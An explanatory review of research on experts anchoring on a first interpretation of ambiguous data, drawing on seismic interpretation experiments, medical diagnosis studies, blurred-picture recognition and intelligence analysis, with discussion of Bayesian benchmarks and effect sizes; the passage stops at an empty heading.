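# Anchoring on a first interpretation when experts read ambiguous data

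## What anchoring on an interpretation is and how an experiment can show it

Anchoring on a first interpretation is the tendency to settle early on one explanation of ambiguous data and then revise it too little when new evidence arrives. Researchers have looked for this tendency in geologists, doctors, forensic examiners and intelligence analysts.

Geophysicists make seismic images, which are pictures of buried rock, by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes. A geologist who learns that an image comes from the North Sea expects to see normal faults, because the crust there stretched in the distant past. Normal faults are breaks along which one block of rock drops relative to its neighbour as the crust extends. Looking for them often works well, but in some places compression later pushed the blocks back up along the same breaks. A geologist intent on finding normal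 faults may miss this reversal, called inversion. Alcalde, Bond and colleagues (2019) give this example in *Fault interpretation in seismic reflection data* but did not test it.

### Definitions

Data are ambiguous when more than one interpretation fits them about equally well. Seismic images are usually ambiguous because echoes show the rock's properties only indirectly, and because recording, processing and display add uncertainty. A faint shadow on an X-ray or a smudged fingerprint can also be ambiguous. Ambiguity also depends on what else the reader knows. If an oil company drills through the disputed part of an image, only one interpretation may still fit.

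To interpret such data, an expert has to apply a conceptual model, a general account such as "the crust stretched here and the rocks broke along faults". Alcalde and colleagues give the example of turbidites, the beds that underwater avalanches of sediment leave behind. A geologist's conceptual model of turbidites includes how they form, the usual sequence of layers, their composition and the structures that go with them. A geologist who recognises a turbidite from a few visible features can therefore predict many details that the image doesn't show.

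Anchoring on an interpretation means giving a first interpretation more weight than its evidence warrants, so that later evidence changes it too little. Geologists also use the term conceptual model anchoring. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review of emergency care outside hospitals, gives the example of a clinician who mistakes a tear in the aorta for a heart attack, then cannot use the conflicting findings to correct the diagnosis. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning*, a paper on how doctors handle probabilities, defines anchoring as setting the final probability inappropriately close to a starting value. In its account, the starting value may be irrelevant to the case, or the doctor may undervalue new information that does not support the first impression.

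Context information is what a reader learns about a case apart from the data, such as the location of a seismic survey or a referring doctor's suspicion. Ground truth is the known correct answer that researchers score interpretations against.

### Numbers as anchors

The word "anchoring" comes from experiments with numbers. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked participants to estimate the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

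This is numerical anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon, though psychologists have since proposed other explanations. In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard, without being given an anchor. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, which is somewhat closer to what an expert does when forming a first impression.

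Professional training does not remove anchoring. *How can geologic decision-making under uncertainty be improved?* (Wilson, Bond and Shipley, 2019) describes a 2006 experiment in which Englich and colleagues had expert judges roll loaded dice before sentencing a hypothetical shoplifter. Judges who rolled a three gave an average sentence of five months, while those who rolled a nine gave an average of eight.

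A first interpretation differs from a random number spun on a wheel in ways that affect how to test for anchoring. The number is irrelevant to the question, so any influence it has is an error, whereas a first interpretation usually has some bearing on the data. People can adjust a numerical estimate slightly, but a geologist who gives up the idea of stretching has to redraw the faults, the layers and the geological history together. An interpretation also directs attention, since a reader with normal faults in mind will search for them. In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, a study of criminal procedure, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) describe a related process in which people resolve ambiguity by making the evidence cohere, and a tentative first interpretation may then bias their view of conflicting evidence. Engel and colleagues add that the same process could instead favour whatever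 comes last.

Researchers disagree about whether "anchoring" should cover both cases. Wilson and colleagues write that in science anchors take the form of initial hypotheses or interpretations. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, use the term more strictly. They point out that an anchor in the original sense can be meaningless, while a diagnosis that a patient suggests to a doctor brings a specific disease to mind and may influence the doctor differently. Either way, the wheel of fortune experiment is weak evidence that experts anchor on interpretations, so that claim needs to be tested separately.

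### Neighbouring biases

Framing is a change in judgement that comes from describing the same facts differently, for instance as a 60% chance to win or a 40% chance to lose. Availability is the habit of judging by what comes most easily to mind. Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007), in *What do you think this is?*, give the example of a geologist who has just spent six months on compressed and folded mountain belts and thinks of them first on seeing a new image. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for an existing belief and to neglect evidence against it. Premature closure, as Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, is accepting a diagnosis early and then cutting short the consideration of alternatives.

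These labels overlap in practice. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives an example of framing in which a scan request mentions probable Crohn's disease, leading the radiologist to discount a cancer. But the request does more than describe the facts differently, because it adds an opinion. Bond and colleagues use the term anchoring for a very similar case from geology, in which an interpreter who knows that an image comes from the Gulf of Mexico considers only structures that moving salt produces. Martínez and Martínez note that even specialists in diagnostic error frequently disagree about which biases a given case shows.

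Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe the process directly by timing 58 medical students as they read case descriptions. The students spent 0.49 seconds per word on ordinary cases and 0.44 on cases with a misleading clue near the beginning, which fits premature closure. The researchers acknowledge that confirmation bias could produce the same difference if students read on only to verify what they already thought. They also urged students to work fast and told them that first impressions are often correct, which may have contributed.

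### A benchmark for the right amount of change

Anyone who claims that a reader gave an interpretation too much weight needs a standard for the right amount. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress the importance of optimal models in measuring bias of any kind. For beliefs that change with evidence the usual model is Bayes' rule, which Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) write in a ratio form that amounts to a single multiplication:

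odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose hypothesis A is that the crust stretched and hypothesis B is that compression shortened it, and a reader considers them equally likely (odds of 1 to 1). One item of evidence favours A by 4 to 1, which raises the probability of A to 80%. The next item favours B by 4 to 1, which divides the odds by four and returns the probability to 50%. If the reader sees the items in the opposite order, the probability of A falls to 20% and then returns to 50%. Bayesian updating gives the same result in any order because it multiplies the odds. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) contrasts this with the human mind's sensitivity to order.

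Now suppose a reader halves the weight of whichever item comes second. Two separate items of 2 to 1 are worth one item of 4 to 1, so a 4 to 1 item at half weight counts as 2 to 1. If the A item comes first, the odds for A rise to 4 to 1 and then fall only to 2 to 1, which is a 67% probability of A. If the B item comes first, the reader ends at 33%. The same evidence leads to final judgements a third of the probability scale apart, depending on its order.

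A difference like this, caused only by the order in which the same evidence arrives, is an order effect. Psychologists call it primacy when the earliest evidence counts for more and recency when the latest does. Only primacy fits anchoring on a first interpretation. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) explains primacy as too little adjustment to new information and recency as too much. A reader who halved the weight of the earlier item would show recency, ending at 33% where the reader above ends at 67%.

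The benchmark also exposes a weakness in comparisons of order. A reader who halves the weight of both items ends at 50% whichever comes first, and so shows no order effect. In simple problems about drawing balls from urns, people repeatedly judged evidence to be weaker than it was, a finding that researchers had labelled conservatism and that Tversky and Kahneman mention. If two items both favour A by 4 to 1, the correct answer is 16 to 1, or 94%, but a reader who halves their weight stops at 80%. That reader changes too little for a reason unrelated to a first interpretation.

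Real evidence has no given likelihood ratio, so in a mock criminal case Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant was guilty, and how likely if not. The two answers give each person's own likelihood ratio, from which the researcher can calculate what that person ought to conclude. But this method can miss anchoring. If an early interpretation changes how strong the later evidence looks, it also distorts the person's answers, so their conclusion can match the calculated value perfectly even though they anchored.

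### When leaning on early information is correct

Experts often have good reason to hold on to what they learned first. Many of the geoscientists in the 2007 experiment by Bond and colleagues asked where in the world their image came from. In ordinary work they would have known, and the true location is evidence about what the image shows. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine out of ten comparable images from a region show stretching, and that the image in hand fits stretching and compression equally well. The reader should start with odds of 9 to 1 for stretching. If a later observation favours compression by 4 to 1, the odds fall to 9 to 4, or 69% for stretching. A reader who gives that observation half its weight, treating it as only 2 to 1, ends at 82%. Both readers draw normal faults, the kind that stretching produces, so a researcher who collects only the finished drawings cannot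 tell which reader anchored.

Medicine has the same problem. In an example that Juslin and colleagues use, 2% of people have a disease, and a test comes out positive in 96% of those who have it and 8% of those who do not. A positive result favours the disease by 12 to 1, but the probability of disease is then still only about 20%, because the disease was so unlikely to begin with, so a doctor who remains doubtful is not making an error. For the same reason, one of the examples in *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* looks doubtful. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* treats it as an error when doctors discharge patients from the low-urgency part of an emergency department whom they would have admitted from the high-urgency part, and calls the location irrelevant. But staff normally send patients to one part or the other after a first assessment,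 so the location is some evidence of how ill they are.

*Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* raises this objection to a large body of work on biased belief, arguing that many study designs yield results that are not obviously inconsistent with Bayesian updating. An experiment on anchoring can meet the objection by supplying a first interpretation that is uninformative or false, so that relying on it does not improve accuracy. It can also compare readers who all end up with the same information, so that the evidence itself cannot explain any difference between them.

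### Five designs

In the simplest experiment, the researcher gives a first interpretation to one group of readers and not to another, or gives two groups opposite interpretations of the same image. If readers are assigned to the groups at random, the interpretation must have caused any systematic difference in their readings. Whether that difference is an error depends on what the readers had reason to believe. If they know that the interpretation is random, as they knew the wheel was, any shift towards it is an error. A false diagnosis in a doctor's note is harder to judge. Readers who know from experience that such notes are usually right have good reason to trust them, so the experiment shows how much a wrong note reduces their accuracy, but not that they reasoned badly.

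Martínez and Martínez propose a more elaborate version for medicine. Some doctors would get a clue that suggests a disease, and others a neutral one, such as "you are the 47th patient today". Half of each group would write down their own hypotheses before the clue and half after it. A third group would get no clue. The neutral clue would isolate the effect of an arbitrary anchor, and the suggestive one would show what a meaningful hypothesis adds. They report no results.

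Researchers can test for anchoring by giving two groups the same items in opposite orders and comparing their final judgements. They need neither ground truth nor the likelihood ratios, because the benchmark is the same for both groups whatever weight each item deserves. If the earlier items influence the judgements more, that is strong evidence of primacy. However, readers may assume that whoever arranged the case put the most important item first, in which case the order itself gives them information. Many real sequences also cannot be reversed, such as examining a patient and then taking a biopsy.

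With staged release, one group gets the data in steps and another gets the same data all at once. The steps resemble how evidence reaches many experts, such as a scan one day and a laboratory result the next. If the staged group does worse against ground truth, the staging did some harm, but the cause is less clear, because readers who work in stages may also spend more time, forget early details or grow tired. Researchers also often ask for a provisional answer at each stage, and giving one may commit people to it. Engel and colleagues varied the provisional assessment separately from the order of the evidence, which allows them to examine that possibility.

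Another approach is to record an expert's reading before new information arrives and measure how much it changes. In 2003, Rankey and Mitchell gave six seismic interpreters extra data from wells after they had finished their interpretations, and they mostly saw little need for change. Martínez and Martínez criticise an experiment on diagnoses that patients suggest for not recording an initial reading. Without one, nobody can tell whether the suggestion moved doctors off an earlier view or gave them a hypothesis they then tried to confirm. Small changes alone are weak evidence of anchoring, because the well data may not have justified larger ones. To find out, a researcher needs a benchmark or a second group who see the well data from the start.

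The remaining source is field records, which, unlike exercises on paper, cover real cases with real consequences. They can also run to very large numbers. Their weakness is that the first interpretation was not assigned at random. Patients who arrive with one label differ from patients who arrive with another, and some of those differences will not be in the file. The review of emergency care outside hospitals cites a registry study by Lucas and colleagues of patients whom doctors sent to an ordinary ward and then had to move to intensive care within 48 hours. Among the 2019 cases in which the diagnoses did not agree, anchoring was the most prominent cognitive bias. To label a case as anchoring, someone has to infer a doctor's reasoning from a file, often knowing the outcome, and people who know the outcome tend to find the early signs clearer than they were.

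### Measures of effect size

Studies of anchoring report their results in several units. Al Essa and colleagues, for example, report the percentage of cases in which students gave a particular wrong diagnosis. Each student diagnosed twelve cases, some of which included a true but misleading detail, such as an old operation for prostate cancer in a patient who actually had cirrhosis of the liver. Students gave the wrong diagnosis suggested by the detail in 13% of cases when it was absent and 33% when it appeared near the start.

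The percentage-point difference is one figure subtracted from the other, here 20 points, or twenty more wrong diagnoses of that type for every hundred patients. When the misleading detail came at the end instead, the rate of these diagnoses was 30%. Including the detail therefore made a difference of 17 to 20 points, while changing its position made a difference of about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Only the comparison between early and late placement holds the information constant.

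An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups of people. Odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 33% is odds of about 0.49 and 13% is odds of about 0.15. Dividing 0.49 by 0.15 gives an odds ratio of about 3.3, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Odds ratios can make small differences look large. A rise in errors from 1% to 3% is only two percentage points, but its odds ratio is 3.1, nearly the same as for the rise from 13% to 33%. An odds ratio is also easy to confuse with a likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of a piece of evidence.

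For scores and other continuous measures, researchers often use the standardised difference, also known as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean. Al Essa and colleagues chose their sample size from earlier experiments in which the means differed by about 0.15 and the standard deviation was about 0.20, giving a standardised difference of 0.75. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly 77% of one group then score above the other group's average. Researchers can use the measure to compare experiments that used different scales, but it depends on how varied the readers are. Among specialists whose scores had a standard deviation of only 0.10, the same difference of 0.15 would give a standardised difference of 1.5, even though the misleading information had shifted their average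 by the same amount.

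## Blurred pictures brought slowly into focus

In 1964 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter published *Interference in visual recognition* in *Science*. They projected colour slides of everyday subjects, such as a dog standing on grass or a fire hydrant, and brought each one slowly into focus. People who first saw a picture badly out of focus recognised it less often than people who first saw it slightly out of focus, although both groups ended with the same image. Psychologists now call this effect perceptual interference.

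Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Object Recognition's Garden Path*. Viewers sat in two semicircular rows, on average 3.5 metres from the screen, and saw eight pictures. Each picture began at one of three degrees of blur, and the experimenters took 13, 35 or 122 seconds to sharpen it. They always stopped at the same point, short of full focus, and then asked what the picture showed.

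*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999), which presents an economic model of how people cling to beliefs, describes an experiment in which about 90 people tried to identify blurred pictures as they were slowly brought into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started from severe blur identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who started from light blur.

### Why the starting blur should not matter

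Blurring replaces each point of a picture with an average of the points around it. The blurrier versions can therefore be worked out from the sharper one, so the early views in this experiment contained no information that the last view lacked. Given the last image, the earlier ones have a likelihood ratio of 1, and someone who follows Bayes' rule would do equally well from any starting point. If viewers do worse after a blurrier start, the early exposure did harm. Researchers don't have to estimate how much weight the early views deserved, which is a difficulty in most experiments on anchoring.

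A picture that starts blurrier passes through more levels of blur, so the experimenter must either let those viewers watch for longer or give them less time at each level. Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff (2005), in *Object identification in preschool children and adults*, kept the total time equal at 18 seconds. Viewers with the blurrier start saw 30 images for 0.6 seconds each, and the others saw only the clearer 15, for 1.2 seconds each. The first group therefore had half as long with each of the clearer images, which could explain part of their disadvantage. Bernstein and colleagues cite the 1964 experiment as a precedent for equalising the total time. Rabin and Schrag write instead that the pace of focusing in that experiment was the same for everyone, in which case the people who started from severe blur watched for longer.

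### Replications and their size

Rohrlich and colleagues dealt with the timing problem by giving people 15 seconds for every view, including the last. Forty psychology students tried to name 30 line drawings, each blurred to five levels. Each student saw some drawings only at the clearest level and others in a series that started one to four levels blurrier and grew clearer, guessing after every view. On a first view, students named 26% of the drawings at the heaviest blur and 79% at the lightest. Starting at a blurrier level lowered recognition at nearly every later level.

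The researchers put the standardised difference at 1.07. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that size would put about 86% of the better group above the worse group's average. For the 1964 experiment they give an eta squared of 0.78, meaning the experimental conditions accounted for 78% of the variation in scores. A standardised difference of 1.07 between two equal groups corresponds to only about 22%. The newer figure is probably the better guide because it comes from 30 pictures per person, while Bruner and Potter used eight. But each student in the newer study took part in every condition, so the figure may not compare directly with results from separate groups.

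Bernstein and colleagues also replicated the effect in 16 adults and 48 children aged three to five. They made drawings hard to see by blurring, shrinking or cropping them, or by adding visual noise. With every method, all four age groups recognised objects later when the drawings started out harder to see. The drawings kept getting clearer until they were easy to identify, and adults eventually named 98.6% of them. In that experiment, at least, early exposure delayed recognition but seldom prevented it.

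### Whether wrong guesses did the harm

Bruner and Potter attributed the interference partly to "the difficulty of rejecting incorrect hypotheses based on substandard cues". On this account, a viewer who sees a hog in the blur keeps seeing one until the picture plainly contradicts it. Wyatt and Campbell had similarly explained an earlier experiment of this kind in *On the liability of stereotype or hypothesis* (1951), blaming "unverified hypothesizing or guessing". If these explanations are right, perceptual interference is a simple case of anchoring on an interpretation.

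Bruner and Potter had some observers watch pictures go from extreme to moderate blur while others watched them go from moderate to extreme. Bernstein and colleagues report that the people who watched pictures clear up did far worse. Both groups saw the same range of blur, so exposure alone, including any tiredness or confusion it causes, cannot explain the gap. However, the people whose pictures got worse had their best view first and only had to remember what they had recognised. The comparison shows that order matters, but not that wrong guesses were responsible.

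Snodgrass and Hirshman tested the guessing account more directly in 1991 by telling some participants after each view whether their answer was right or wrong. If people simply keep an answer until something contradicts it, this feedback should have removed the interference. Rohrlich and colleagues report that it made no significant difference. The result counts against that explanation, but it is weaker evidence against a broader kind of anchoring, because someone who learns that "hog" is wrong may still be looking for a large animal and guess "bull" next.

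Rohrlich and colleagues looked at whether a wrong guess was worse than no guess. In their first experiment, students gave a correct answer 44% of the time after a wrong guess and 43% after leaving the previous answer blank. The researchers take this as a sign that naming the object wrongly doesn't cause the trouble. But the students chose when to guess, and a blank may mean the picture was especially hard. If so, wrong guesses did some harm, because otherwise the students would have done better on the easier pictures where they had guessed. A student who wrote nothing may also have had a vague idea of what the picture showed.

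### What else could persist from the first view

Snodgrass and Hirshman proposed that a first view activates perceptual structures that stay active for a while and strengthen the wrong candidates. Luo and Snodgrass's 1994 "competitive activation model" of picture and word identification is an explanation of this kind. Such explanations predict that the interference will fade if something interrupts the sequence. Snodgrass and Hirshman found less interference when people added two numbers between views, and Luo and Snodgrass found that it disappeared with a very simple task. Schulkind (2000), in *Perceptual interference decays over short unfilled intervals*, found that it disappeared after a blank screen lasting well under a second.

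These researchers all used pictures with pieces missing, and Rohrlich and colleagues argue that this explains why their effects were so fragile. They think the damage happens when the viewer divides the blurred image into objects and background. They cite a 1964 study by Davison in which people looked at a picture of a black puppy with a dark shadow beneath it. Viewers who took the shadow for part of the body guessed bull, hog and grand piano. More guessing couldn't lead them to the right answer, because they were trying to name a shape that wasn't there. Blurred pictures have smooth, continuous shapes that invite such mistakes, while scattered fragments suggest no particular shape.

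Their experiments support part of this. When 24 students saw objects in fragments, beginning with 10% of the picture and ending with 30%, the early views caused no statistically significant interference. A matching experiment with blurred pictures produced clear interference, and the difference between the two experiments was significant. Interference from blurred pictures also persisted across gaps of up to 105 seconds filled with other pictures, which brief activation does not easily explain. But students in that experiment had to check their previous answer before each new view, so they may have carried the guess across the gap themselves.

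Other results fit less well. The researchers expected pictures of several objects, such as three elephants, to cause more interference because viewers would group the parts wrongly. These pictures were harder to recognise but did not increase interference. Only 11% of the wrong first answers showed a mistake about the number of objects, so the manipulation may have failed. The researchers also flashed pictures for a tenth of a second, each followed by a scrambled image to stop the brain from processing the picture further. Interference was no longer significant, but its size did not differ significantly from that in an otherwise identical experiment without the scrambled image.

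Bernstein and colleagues also found the effect with cropped and noisy pictures, although their timing may have contributed. Psychologists call the version with words cue depreciation. In the example from Loterre's *cue depreciation effect*, an entry in an online scientific thesaurus, people who have studied the word "raindrop" complete it more easily from one fragment, r_i__rop, than from a series of fragments that builds up to it. Word fragments have no objects and background to confuse, so that kind of mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

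### Ignoring evidence and misreading it

Rabin and Schrag call the 1964 result anchoring, in which someone who has formed a hypothesis stops paying attention to new evidence. They distinguish it from confirmatory bias, in which the person keeps looking but misreads the evidence as support. They argue that anchoring can be consistent with Bayesian reasoning, because attention takes effort and a person who feels sure enough may sensibly stop looking. This could apply to a viewer who is certain of having seen a hog, but it does not easily explain why the students who left an answer blank did no better afterwards.

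In their model, misreading evidence can be much more damaging than ignoring it, which only leaves people's beliefs unchanged. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the evidence favours the truth and 40% favours a false hypothesis, which a person currently believes. If that person misreads a quarter of the true evidence as support for the false hypothesis, they see 55% of the evidence as favouring it and grow more confident in it as evidence accumulates. We can't tell from the recognition rates which error occurred, since a viewer who fails to name the dog at the end may have stopped looking or may have taken each sharper view for a better picture of a hog. The adults in Bernstein and colleagues' study eventually named nearly every picture, so they at least were not trapped by an early wrong guess.

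### From blurred slides to intelligence analysis

In the chapter *Perception* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) uses Bruner and Potter's experiment to argue that seeing a situation early can be a handicap. The book republishes articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He chose the psychological findings that seemed most relevant to their work, and acknowledged that psychologists might complain of oversimplification.

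An intelligence analyst is among the first to look at a new problem, when the evidence is at its poorest. Heuer argues that the analyst forms a tentative hypothesis anyway and grows more confident in it the longer the situation stays unclear. New reports arrive in small increments, and each may be too weak to change the analyst's mind, even if together they would be enough to. Policymakers who first look at the problem later, with better information, therefore have an advantage. Heuer adds that analysts face pressure to explain an event within two or three days, and that once they have put an assessment in writing, they and their organisation have an interest in defending it. He recommends suspending judgement for as long as possible and periodically re-examining important problems from the ground up.

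Heuer also describes a series of drawings that change almost imperceptibly from a man into a woman. People keep seeing the figure they started with for longer than people who started from the other end. This is weaker evidence of error than the blurred slides, because if one drawing clearly showed a man and the next looks almost identical, it is reasonable to expect a man again.

His account of the blur experiment goes a little beyond what Bruner and Potter did. He writes that people maintain the first interpretation until the contradiction "forces itself upon our consciousness". But Bruner and Potter stopped before the picture was fully in focus and asked viewers what it showed, so they did not observe when viewers changed their minds.

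Heuer was more careful in the book than he had been before about applying the finding from viewers of blurred pictures to analysts. In his article on military deception in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981), he warns in general about applying laboratory results to the real world, but he writes without further condition that the finding "suggests" analysts are at a disadvantage. In the book, he draws that conclusion only if the results "can be generalized" to analysts. He gives little evidence that they can. In a footnote to the 1981 article, he mentions that he had successfully repeated several experiments with intelligence analysts, but these were small classroom demonstrations that he did not report, and he does not name the experiments.

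Heuer's claim that analysts face ambiguous data is better supported. *In the Face of Ambiguity* (2023), a study of 26 analysts who work with imagery for military intelligence, found that ambiguity was "ubiquitous" in their work. That finding doesn't show whether early exposure makes analysts less accurate. Heuer also cites the US intelligence agencies' own review of their work before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, which found that analysts were hastily comparing each day's reports with the previous day's instead of considering all the evidence together. This supports his point about small increments. However, the review did not compare those analysts with people who came to the problem late, and analysts who mainly compare today's reports with yesterday's may be as likely to neglect old evidence as to cling to it.

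A bigger difference between the slides and an analyst's files is that the last slide contained everything in the earlier ones, so seeing those first could only hurt. In intelligence work, an early report may contain something that never appears again, such as the account of a source who later disappears. An analyst who was there from the start may therefore know more than a policymaker who arrives later, and any harm from a premature interpretation has to be weighed against that.

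Analysts can also go back to the file, consult colleagues and take weeks over a question, which Bruner and Potter's viewers could not do. And if Rohrlich and colleagues are right that the interference comes from how the eye and brain divide up a blurred scene, it may not extend to written reports. Separate reports are more like scattered fragments than a smooth blur, and with fragments the effect is weak and a short break can remove it. The experiments are more comparable to professional work when the evidence is an image that improves, such as when a radiologist sees a poor scan and then a better one.

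An experiment that gave analysts the reports from a real file in stages, in the order they arrived, would test Heuer's claim much more directly than the slides do.

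## 412 geoscientists and one synthetic seismic image

Geologists who explore for oil and gas often receive their evidence in stages, with a seismic section first and the results of a drilled well later. A seismic section is an image of a vertical slice through the ground. The horizontal axis is distance, but the vertical axis is usually the time an echo took to return, so the image shows depth only approximately. Bands across the image mark boundaries between rocks with different properties, and geologists read most of them as layers. Where the bands break off or step up or down, a geologist may draw a fault. The image shows only where the rocks are now, so the geologist has to work out how they got there. Layers that arch upwards may have buckled under compression, or rising salt may have pushed them up. A seismic image alone may not distinguish such an arch from a buried reef (Macrae, 2013,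 *Uncertainty in geoscience interpretation*). A vertical slice also doesn't show movement towards or away from the viewer. Several geological histories can therefore fit the same section.

### Six interpreters and new well data

In *That's why it's called interpretation* (2003), Rankey and Mitchell had six geoscientists interpret seismic and well data from a carbonate reef system. In this kind of work, interpreters draw the top and bottom of a rock layer, and software then calculates properties of the echoes between the two lines, called seismic attributes. Companies use these to predict how porous the rock is and its net-to-gross ratio, the share of the layer that could yield oil or gas. The predictions therefore depend on where the interpreter draws the lines. According to Macrae, the six people's predictions varied considerably where the data were uncertain. Bond (2015), in *Uncertainty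 in Structural Interpretation*, singles out the net-to-gross predictions.

Partway through their study, Rankey and Mitchell gave the interpreters more well data. According to Alcalde and colleagues, the wells indicated changes in porosity and net-to-gross that did not fit the first interpretations, yet most of the interpreters felt no need to revise those interpretations substantially. Bond regards this as anchoring, as do Alcalde and colleagues.

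This may be anchoring, but porosity readings from a well are more direct evidence against a porosity prediction than against the lines an interpreter drew, so keeping the lines and correcting the porosity would have been a sensible use of the wells. There was also no comparison group that had all the well data from the start. And a sample of six people can show that interpreters sometimes stick to their first interpretation, but it is too small to show how often they do.

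### Building an image with a known answer

Researchers who use real seismic sections rarely know the right answer, so Bond and colleagues built a synthetic section for their 2007 experiment. They stretched a computer model of flat, even layers cut by a fault, so that one block dropped along the fault while new sediment piled up on top. They then compressed the model so that the block moved back up, a sequence called inversion. A geophysics company calculated the seismic image that such rocks would produce.

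The researchers designed the image to allow several realistic interpretations. They sketched some of these before the experiment, including a fold over a fault formed by compression, sideways movement along a fault, and a body of salt that had pushed into the layers.

In 2005 and 2006 the researchers handed out the image on a sheet of A4 paper, with a questionnaire on the back, at conferences, workshops and universities in Europe, North America and the Middle East. They collected 412 interpretations. Bond, Johnson and Ellis later reported in *Structural model creation* that a third of the participants had more than 15 years' experience, 27% were students, and most of the rest were in between. Participants took about 20 minutes on average.

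Participants had no well data, no neighbouring sections and no location. The questionnaire stated that the section had been created by forward modelling, that is, by calculating an image from a chosen geological history. Few of the people who discussed the exercise with the researchers seemed to have taken this in.

### What the participants drew

The researchers sorted the answers by the main type of movement they showed. The last column below excludes the unclear answers and gives each type's share of the remaining 68%.

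| Main interpretation | All 412 answers | Classifiable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compression (thrust faults) | 26% | 38% |
| Both stretching and compression (inversion) | 21% | 31% |
| Rising salt or mud | 8% | 12% |
| Stretching | 6% | 9% |
| Other, such as a reef | 5% | 7% |
| Sideways movement (strike-slip) | 2% | 3% |
| Unclear | 32% | |

Only 10% of participants showed both stretching and compression on a single structure, as in the model. Another 11% also counted as correct but showed the two movements in different parts of the section, for instance on separate faults.

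Bond and colleagues use the term "conceptual uncertainty" for the range of concepts that geoscientists could apply to a single set of data. They argue that it can matter more than uncertainty about exactly where a layer or fault lies, because every later calculation depends on the concept. As one measure of its size, two people picked at random from those with classifiable answers would have given the same type of answer only about 27% of the time.

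The participants disagreed less about where to look. Of them, 69% noticed one of the fault's two main segments, 68% noticed the other, and 62% marked an area with almost no signal. In the model, this area contained a small branch of the fault, but many participants labelled it as gas or as rising salt or mud. Still, only 23% highlighted all three main strands of the fault.

### How many were wrong

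Bond and colleagues report that 79% of participants applied the wrong concept. That figure covers everyone outside the 21%, including the 32% whose answers the researchers could not classify. They could classify an answer only if it showed layers offset across a fault, arrows or labels for the direction of movement, or a written note. Someone who recognised the inversion but drew only the faults would have counted as unclear, and therefore as wrong. Only 47% of participants clearly chose another concept. If the unclear answers had divided like the others, about 31% of the whole group would have recognised both movements.

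The same rule affects another finding. The researchers counted how many techniques each person used, such as tracing layers, outlining features or adding arrows and notes. Of the 176 people who used one technique, 13% recognised the inversion, compared with 25% of the 202 who used two and 52% of the 31 who used three. Bond and colleagues suggest that people who used more techniques had examined the image more thoroughly. But arrows, notes and traced layers also made an answer classifiable, so these people were more likely to get credit for what they had seen.

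A reader can reason well and still give an answer that differs from the model. Suppose three histories fit an image equally well and the readers know nothing else about it. Even if every reader weighed the evidence perfectly, only about a third would match the model. Bond and colleagues say the low share of correct answers is perhaps not surprising, because several geologically sound solutions fit the image. The image was probably somewhat less ambiguous than in this example, since nearly all of the few people who wrote down or sketched the geological history recognised the inversion.

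### Did specialists see their own specialty?

The researchers asked participants for their main field of expertise in a questionnaire and compared specialists in each type of movement with everyone else, leaving out people who named more than one field. The group sizes below are estimates from the rounded percentages that Bond, Johnson and Ellis later published.

| Field of expertise | Approximate number of specialists | Specialists who drew it | Others who drew it |
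|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust | 54 | 29% | 27% |
| Inversion | 8 | 25% | 20% |
| Extension | 74 | 10% | 3% |
| Salt or mud | 16 | 13% | 7% |
| Strike-slip | 49 | 0% | 3% |

The gap for thrust specialists amounts to about one person. For inversion, 25% of eight specialists is two people. The difference is clearest for extension, or stretching, which about seven specialists drew, compared with two expected at the other participants' rate. Across all five fields, roughly 27 of 200 specialists drew their own specialty, compared with about 21 expected at the other participants' rates. The whole effect is therefore about six people, most of them extension specialists. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that not all the differences are statistically significant and that the pattern does not hold across the group as a whole.

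Even the extension result is hard to interpret as bias. The model was stretched before it was compressed, so a specialist in extension who drew normal faults had recognised half of its history. Specialists may be better at spotting signs of the type of movement they study.

The paper also shows individual drawings that match the interpreters' expertise. Two professionals, each with more than 15 years' experience, marked the same features near the top of the section as faults. The thrust specialist drew thrust faults and the extension specialist drew normal faults, but in the model the features were not faults. A doctoral student who worked on salt drew a dome of rising salt. These examples illustrate how expertise could steer an interpretation, but the researchers picked them because they matched. With 412 drawings to choose from, they could have found a few matches even if expertise had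 no influence.

Later papers have sometimes overstated the result. Wilson and colleagues write that the experts' interpretations were related to their main field and that the setting most dominant in memory "was the one selected", but 71% of the thrust specialists and 90% of the extension specialists drew something else or gave an unclear answer. Wilson and colleagues call this availability bias, not anchoring. If the effect is real, that is the better label, because a specialist who thinks of thrust faults first has not yet been given any evidence against that idea.

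### Experience and training

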